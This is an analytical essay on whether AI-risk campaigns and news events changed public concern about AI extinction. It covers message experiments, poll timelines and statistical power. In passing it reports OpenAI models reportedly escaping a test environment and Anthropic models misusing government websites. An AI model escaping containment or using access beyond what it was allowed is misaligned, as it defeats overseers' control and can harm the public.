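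The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. However, the two versions ran in separate rounds, without random assignment between them, and the samples were tiny. The reversal is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it doesn't establish that removing the counterarguments raised estimates.

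The argument from expert opinion did worst. A reader of the post suggested this was because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%, which was well below what the average participant already believed. It may therefore have reassured people.

### Extinction or everyday harms

Campaigners disagree about whether to lead with the risk of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue against it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* because they think people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They argue that harms to jobs and children are easier to picture, and that concern about them could build support for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

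To test this, they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the messages, chosen at random, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. A person therefore saw each message three or four times on average. In its simplest form, a message's score is

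(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk came last of the six overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The messages that appeared together were chosen at random, which makes the ranking fair. But nobody measured respondents' views of AI before or after, and there was no control group. The scores are also purely relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some messages must score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 would persuade people or none would. Extinction's last place is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction raise concern about it.

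A theme's score also depends on its three messages. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it. The wording chosen for extinction might have affected that theme's score in the same way. The method also relies on people knowing what would move them, and they often don't. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a case where people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but a randomised trial with the protest movement Extinction Rebellion found that urgent instructions worked better. LSE says the trial reached more than 350,000 Facebook users.

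Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has tried to measure something closer to behaviour. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed showing people different harms and recording actions such as signing a petition. In the resulting trial of 3,467 British adults, human extinction again came last. On an index of willingness to act, it scored 14, compared with 100 for environmental harms and only 58 for jobs. Focus groups cited by Trippenbach and colleagues may explain why jobs did not score higher. People cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So there is fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor first message for getting the general public to act, but much weaker evidence that jobs are the best one.

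One argument for speaking plainly about extinction is honesty, which applies even if other messages do better in experiments. In a discussion of its research, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about such dangers, argued that people can cope with frightening information and have a right to it. It drew a comparison with climate change, saying that many people would be angry to learn that someone had deliberately kept them uninformed about it in the 1990s. A critic in the same discussion disliked measuring success by what is, in effect, a count of people with a new nightmare.

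*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to a Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of "AI doomsday", argues that even a small probability of extinction deserves public discussion, because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. If campaigns talk only about everyday harms such as layoffs, people may demand retraining and job protection, neither of which would stop a company from building a system it can't control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about everyday harms to create demand for broader safeguards, but their message test did not measure whether it does.

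These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a campaign can open with a familiar harm and still be frank about extinction. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest doing so need not reduce concern about either risk.

### Before-and-after studies

The largest reported effects come from studies with no control group, where everyone sees the message and researchers compare answers before and after.

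| Study | Participants | What they saw | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, first study | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One news article or video | Average estimated chance of extinction by AI this century from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | One of seven news articles or videos | Concern up by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 |
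| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four short texts | 79% said they had become more concerned |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard book talk | Talk, discussion and questions, about an hour | Median estimated chance of extinction or disempowerment from 50% to 70% |

The main problem with this design is the demand effect, people's tendency to give the answer they think the researcher wants. Someone who gives a probability, watches a video about killer AI and is then asked for the probability again can easily guess what that answer is. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) warns of this risk in before-and-after studies of climate opinion. Random assignment to a control group that reads nothing doesn't fully remove the effect, because only the people who read the message get a hint about the expected answer. A control group that reads something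 similar but irrelevant is a better safeguard, which is why the dummy argument about music was useful.

Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average. Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction, both before and after seeing an article or video. The study counted a success if AI moved up the list or was newly added, and no effect if AI moved down. Random changes to the lists would therefore also produce some successes.

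The follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, but its own results make this doubtful. A Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, raised participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points, more than any other item. Another Time article, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4 points, one of the smallest increases. Both ran in the same magazine, so the difference must come from their content or from chance, which could matter with only 50 people in each group.

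Noah Wilson's pilot is more exposed to demand effects than the others because it didn't ask for participants' views beforehand. Participants read for about three minutes and then said how the text had changed their concern. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family, who had an obvious reason to be encouraging. Wilson assigned participants to one of four texts and found no significant difference between the texts. The effect size of 0.228, conventionally a medium one, measures how much responses differed between the texts (√(3 × 1.67 ÷ 96) = 0.228, where 1.67 is the test statistic for those differences). Wilson takes it as confirmation that the texts shifted concern, but it doesn't measure how much reading any of them changed people's minds.

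The Harvard event adds the problem of self-selection, since its audience chose to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 93% of respondents matched across both surveys agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only 89 of the roughly 180 attendees could be matched, and people who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the book.

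The 20-point jump in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one (40–60%) to the middle of the next (60–80%). The average rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed where they were. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the shift, which is

(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵

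Among the 35 people whose answers changed, more moved up than down. Comparing this split with an even one gives strong evidence that the upward shift was not due to chance, but it can't show whether people were persuaded or were being polite.

A more informative result is that newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. One would expect this pattern if the talk gave people new information, though newcomers may also be more eager to please.

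### Warnings replaced by an incident

The research firm Engagious ran dial tests of two scripts with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to show their reactions, and a discussion follows. The tests took place in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Both scripts began with current problems, went on to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

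The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of a real security incident involving an OpenAI model. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect and says people no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible.

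The incident is a plausible reason for the improvement, but the rounds can't isolate its effect. The groups were small, and nobody assigned people at random to one script or the other. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. Other evidence on the choice of messenger is mixed. AI Impacts found that the expert argument did badly. Abel Brodeur and his co-authors found little difference between a scientist and a journalist as the messenger in an online experiment about AI's environmental impact.

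Campaigns may not need to persuade people that AI might kill everyone to win their support for rules meant to prevent it. In the first round, participants supported all six policies, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to these specific measures than to "more regulation" in general.

### Outside the survey

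Almost all of these studies measured opinion within minutes of the message. The Existential Risk Observatory's first study cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, but it did not test whether its own did. Climate research suggests that the share that lasts varies widely. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* cites two studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's doubts about climate change. About 36% of the effect remained after a month in one study, and none remained after two weeks in the other. If the Observatory's 6.8-point rise faded as much as these effects did, between zero and about 2.5 points would remain.

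Participants also had to pay attention, usually because they were paid to take part. Outside a study, people can scroll past a message, and those who stop to read it are more likely to be concerned already, like the audience at Harvard. The Extinction Rebellion trial is a useful model because it placed messages in ordinary Facebook feeds, where people could ignore them.

Finally, campaigns have to compete with opposing messages. Hoes and Gilardi tested headlines about AI's benefits, but on a separate group, so no one saw both those and the headlines about extinction. The counterarguments that AI Impacts listed seem to have turned a small rise into a fall. Engagious tested an opposing script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy, but participants didn't believe much of it. Some conservative men themselves raised a more serious objection, that if the United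 States regulates itself, nothing will bind China to do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, but a script about China would still be a harder test of the safety message than the one Engagious used.

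## Did advocacy or news events cause the shifts?

Experiments show that messages about AI risk can change the views of at least some readers, but there are four competing answers to whether such messages shifted national opinion.

Some people credit the campaigns. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian in September 2023 that its pause letter had made it socially acceptable to voice alarm about AI. Others think opinion follows what AI does. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a conversation in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make voters care about AI risk. Others point to AI's everyday harms, above all lost jobs and unpopular data centres. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that anger about data centres made the public receptive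 to warnings that had made less impression before.

Advocates may also have introduced the idea that AI is dangerous, and events later made it believable. The Engagious dial tests fit this account. Conservatives who had doubted warnings from AI executives took the danger more seriously when a new script described a real incident.

### Five events in eleven weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter on 22 March, and a week later Time ran Eliezer Yudkowsky's article calling for AI development to be shut down. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the risks. CAIS published its statement on extinction on 30 May.

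Two polls, one before these events and one after, show only the total change in opinion. That total combines at least five effects with those of whatever else happened that spring, so the polls can't show how large each one was. The effects also depended on each other. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have made little sense without GPT-4. If it persuaded mainly people who had just seen what the new model could do, the change needed both causes, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

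Pollsters didn't ask the most relevant questions until after the letter. YouGov first asked its extinction question on 3 April, 12 days after the letter and five days after the Time article. It found that 46% were concerned, but the share in February might have been 30%, or already 46%. Questions about a pause have the same problem, because pollsters wrote them in response to the letter.

Some trackers have earlier readings, but they are too far apart to separate the effects of the five events. Pew Research Center recorded its 14-point jump in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, a period that contains all five. Its December interviews began about two weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, so the launch alone probably did not cause the jump. But millions of people trying chatbots for the first time in the following months could still account for much of it.

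In a British series that goes back further, YouGov (2023) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% shortly after the CAIS statement. No other cause's share rose over those last 15 months, and people became no more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, so general pessimism is a poor explanation for the increase. Something specific to AI changed, but the poll can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the warnings, which all came in the same interval. YouGov's account mentions both the new products and the headlines about extinction.

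The American extinction series also includes a YouGov poll from 20 November 2023, between those of April 2023 and March 2025. It found 43% of 1,989 adults very or somewhat concerned, three points lower than in April. Hinton's departure, the CAIS statement and the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park all happened between the April and November polls. These events may have changed few people's minds, their effect may have faded by November, or something else may have reassured the public at the same time. The November result makes it hard to argue that the warnings after April caused a large and lasting rise in concern above April's level.

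### Did the letters change the debate?

Tegmark's claim is mostly about what people felt free to say. Political analysts call the range of positions a politician can safely hold the Overton window. A letter could widen this range without changing anyone's poll answers, if it led officials to discuss ideas in public that they had previously considered too strange.

ChatGPT spread so quickly that politicians would have paid attention to it even if nobody had signed a letter. But its popularity explains interest in AI better than it explains interest in extinction. When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the CAIS statement, he referred to reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", the same two comparisons the statement makes. Advocacy can rarely be traced so directly to a politician's words. This is good evidence that the statement influenced what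 leaders talked about, but it doesn't show how many voters changed their minds.

Trippenbach and colleagues looked for signs of public interest in Google searches. They used worldwide data from August 2021 to September 2025 for three phrases:

- "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when CAIS released its statement, but from a very low base. The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 had little effect.
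- "AI suicide" rose with news coverage of three deaths that followed conversations with chatbots: a Belgian man's, reported in April 2023, and those of two American teenagers, reported in October 2024 and August 2025. The last rise was much the largest, and a smaller one in "AI extinction" accompanied it.
- "AI regulation" stayed near zero until that same month, when it rose too.

The study found little strong evidence that prominent warnings increased public interest in regulation, and found that stories about identifiable victims did more to increase it. Unlike the 2023 polls, its data begin well before the letter and are frequent enough to show which event a peak followed. Based on these data, the CAIS statement did attract attention, at least briefly.

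The conclusion about regulation is weaker. Google Trends shows relative interest, so one large peak makes every other line on the same chart look flat. People can also support regulation without searching for it, and polls found broad support for it while the line for regulation was near zero. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative and recommend long-running surveys, or the donation and membership records of campaign groups, as better measures. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, whose research also supports campaigning on everyday harms.

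### September 2026

The next cluster of events was even tighter. The dates below come mainly from Hendrix and Lichtenberg.

| Date, 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| July | Two OpenAI models reportedly escape a closed test environment; more than 1,100 employees of AI companies then sign a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development |
| 26 August | News reports cover OpenAI's account of a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
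| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Evan Hubinger backs his warning |
| 12 September | News reports cover a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down |
| 13–14 September | News reports cover President Trump's rejection of a slowdown |
| 16–18 September | CBS News/YouGov poll |
| 18–21 September | Economist/YouGov poll |
| 24–28 September | Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polls |
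| 2–5 October | Economist/YouGov poll |
| 9 October | News reports cover Anthropic's disclosure that its models misused government websites |

All of these polls came after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's appeal and Trump's answer, so comparing them with each other can't show what effect any of the three had. Comparing them with polls from the spring doesn't isolate the three events either, because the summer's incidents could also explain any change. Anthropic's disclosure is the only event in the table that can't have affected these polls, since it came four days after the last one finished.

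Coxon's resignation is also hard to classify as advocacy or news. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% in his reply. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems (Fortune, 2026).

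Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes Coxon as resigning "to sound the alarm", which would make the post advocacy. But a researcher leaving a leading company is also news, which journalists would report whatever his aims. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left two months before his shares would have vested. Giving them up probably made his warning more credible than an advertisement with the same text. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which logged the resignation as an event in *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026).

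The most useful approach is to specify the counterfactual. Asking what would have happened if Coxon had left quietly addresses the effect of one person's advocacy. The question for the movement is what would have happened if no safety organisation had spent the previous years arguing that AI could cause extinction, and it is much harder to answer. A campaign group can claim credit for the resignation only if it helped to bring it about or prepared the audience for it. Amodei's appeal was also advocacy, but he heads a company with a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals.

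### Why this warning spread

Previous resignations offer a rough comparison. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI with a post that accused it of neglecting safety, and Lichtenberg reports that it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was "in peril", which drew about a million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, and Forlini (2026) counted over 150 million by 10 September. If the messages were similar, their content can't fully explain why their audiences differed so much in size.

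Lichtenberg's main candidate for the cause is the backlash against data centres. Trackers by Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that opinion shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. But worrying about electricity bills is not a reason to believe AI could cause extinction, and most of the recovery in concern about extinction had come by June 2025, too early for the backlash to have caused it. The backlash may still have made people more willing to listen to critics of AI companies.

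Job fears fit the general shift against AI better. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, and in the same year this group became much more likely to say AI does more harm than good. The two changes could still have a common cause, or people who come to dislike AI may then expect it to destroy jobs. The link between job fears and concern about extinction is weaker still. In YouGov's surveys, the share who were very concerned about job replacement fell slightly while extinction concern rose.

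Lichtenberg also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts shared a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If a cascade produced Coxon's audience, the size of that audience is not evidence that his argument was more persuasive than Leike's. View counts are also a poor measure of influence because they include views from other countries, repeat views and views by people who scrolled past the post.

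The summer's incidents seem at least as important as data centres. The July letter followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models, and Coxon's readers had since heard about other intrusions. This is roughly what the combined explanation predicts, but that explanation is hard to test because it fits almost any sequence that includes both warnings and incidents.

### What the split between left and right suggests

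YouGov found a large rise in extinction concern among liberals and no rise among conservatives. Events that alarmed everyone equally should have raised concern in both groups. One possible reason for the difference is that people took cues from their own party's leaders. Hendrix quotes Trump's argument that "whoever wins AI, wins", and cites a Washington Post report that Democrats were using his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm elections. People who followed the news in September heard Trump dismiss the calls for a slowdown and Democratic leaders attack him for it.

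The party gaps in other polls are consistent with this. In January 2026, 64% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told Fox News that the use of AI was moving too quickly, a gap of 10 points. In a survey that ended on 1 March, YouGov found a nine-point gap in concern that some technology would end the human race. In the three autumn polls on the pace of AI that published party figures, the gap was 22 to 27 points. Because the questions differ, these numbers show a pattern but don't measure how fast the gap grew.

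Cues from leaders can't explain everything. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI had already fallen by August, before the September argument began. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and in three of the four polls that published Republicans' answers, most said AI was moving too fast. Conservatives' views may have stayed the same overall because the incidents alarmed them while the president's confidence reassured them.

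Pollsters could test whether cues from party leaders caused the split between liberals and conservatives by asking respondents how closely they follow politics and whether they have heard warnings about AI. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when party leaders disagree, the voters who follow politics most closely move furthest apart. If leaders' cues caused the split, it should be widest among attentive liberals and conservatives and narrow among people who ignore the news. If liberals are instead more receptive to arguments about extinction, its size should depend more on who has heard those arguments.

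### How small an effect can a poll detect?

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical case, that a campaign reaches 4% of adults and changes the minds of 5% of those it reaches. National opinion then moves by

0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points

For two simple random samples of 1,000 people, with opinion near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000), or about ±4.4 points. The campaign's effect is less than a twentieth of that. To detect a change of size d four times out of five (80% power, in statistical language), each poll needs about

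n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ d²

people. For d = 0.002 that is about 980,000 per poll. With the loss of precision that weighting caused in YouGov's 2025 survey, the requirement would rise to roughly 1.7 million.

Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only changes of about 6.3 points or more. Even if Coxon's post and the coverage of it had reached half of all American adults and persuaded 5% of the people they reached, opinion would have moved by only 2.5 points, and polls of that size would probably have missed it.

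Flat poll results don't show that a campaign failed. It may have had a small effect, or it may have prevented a fall in concern, for instance if new users were coming to like chatbots more. A jump of 10 points is too large to attribute to sampling error, but it is the total effect of everything that happened between the polls. The hypothetical campaign would have contributed a fiftieth of it.

### Designs that could do better

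When something unexpected happens during a survey, researchers can estimate its effect by comparing people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. Joscha Legewie did this in a 2013 study of the Bali bombing of 12 October 2002, which happened during interviews for the European Social Survey. The effect on attitudes to immigrants varied considerably between countries and regions, which a single average would have hidden. The method assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike, but they may not be, because people who are hard to reach tend to be interviewed late.

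A daily survey in March 2023 could have estimated the immediate effects of GPT-4, the pause letter and the Time article separately, because the letter came eight days after GPT-4 and the article seven days after the letter. In September 2026, four days passed between Coxon's post and the reports of Amodei's appeal. But Hubinger and other colleagues replied to Coxon so quickly that a survey could only have measured the combined effect of the post and the replies.

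Re-interviewing the same people measures change more precisely than polling a new sample each time. In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed a panel of about 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, between May and November. They found that the presidential campaign mostly reinforced existing preferences and converted few people. Polls of separate samples would have missed this, because the electorate's totals stay the same whether nobody switches or equal numbers switch each way.

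Re-interviewing the same people multiplies the margin of error on a change by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their answers in the two waves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 waves. Two separate simple random samples of that size would give a margin of about ±3.9 points, and re-interviewing would reduce it to ±2.2 if the correlation were 0.7. A third wave could therefore measure the autumn's change fairly well, but its cause would still be hard to identify. Everyone on the panel lived through the same events in September, and the people who read Coxon's post chose to read it or follow accounts that shared it.

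Random assignment solves that problem, and campaigns can use it outside the laboratory. During Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomly varied when television advertisements began and how many ran in 18 of the state's media markets. Daily polling showed that the advertisements had a strong effect on support for Perry, but it faded within about a week. A before-and-after comparison could therefore have shown a large effect or almost none, depending on whether the second poll was taken while the effect lasted or a fortnight later.

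The same approach would make the hypothetical AI campaign's effect measurable. If the campaign concentrated its advertising in randomly chosen areas containing a fifteenth of the population, it would reach 60% of adults there instead of 4% nationally. If it still persuaded 5% of the people it reached, opinion in those areas would rise by 3 points, and the formula would require about 4,400 interviews there and as many elsewhere. The true number would be higher, because neighbours tend to have similar opinions and the number of areas matters as well as the number of people. National news wouldn't bias the comparison, since it would reach both sets of areas. Posts on X would be harder to study this way because nobody can confine them to a region.

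No regional experiment of this kind on AI-risk advertising appears to have been published. Evaluations of AI campaigns have mostly measured reach and cost. In *How Cost-Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen multiplied the minutes people spent watching videos by ratings of the audience and the message, then divided by the videos' cost. This can help funders compare channels, but a video could score well without changing any viewer's mind.

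Campaigns could also measure the wrong outcome. Jain describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, finished on 3 June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. A warning would do little to change these people's belief about the risk, but it could make the issue more important to them when they vote. An experiment that measured only concern would miss that effect.
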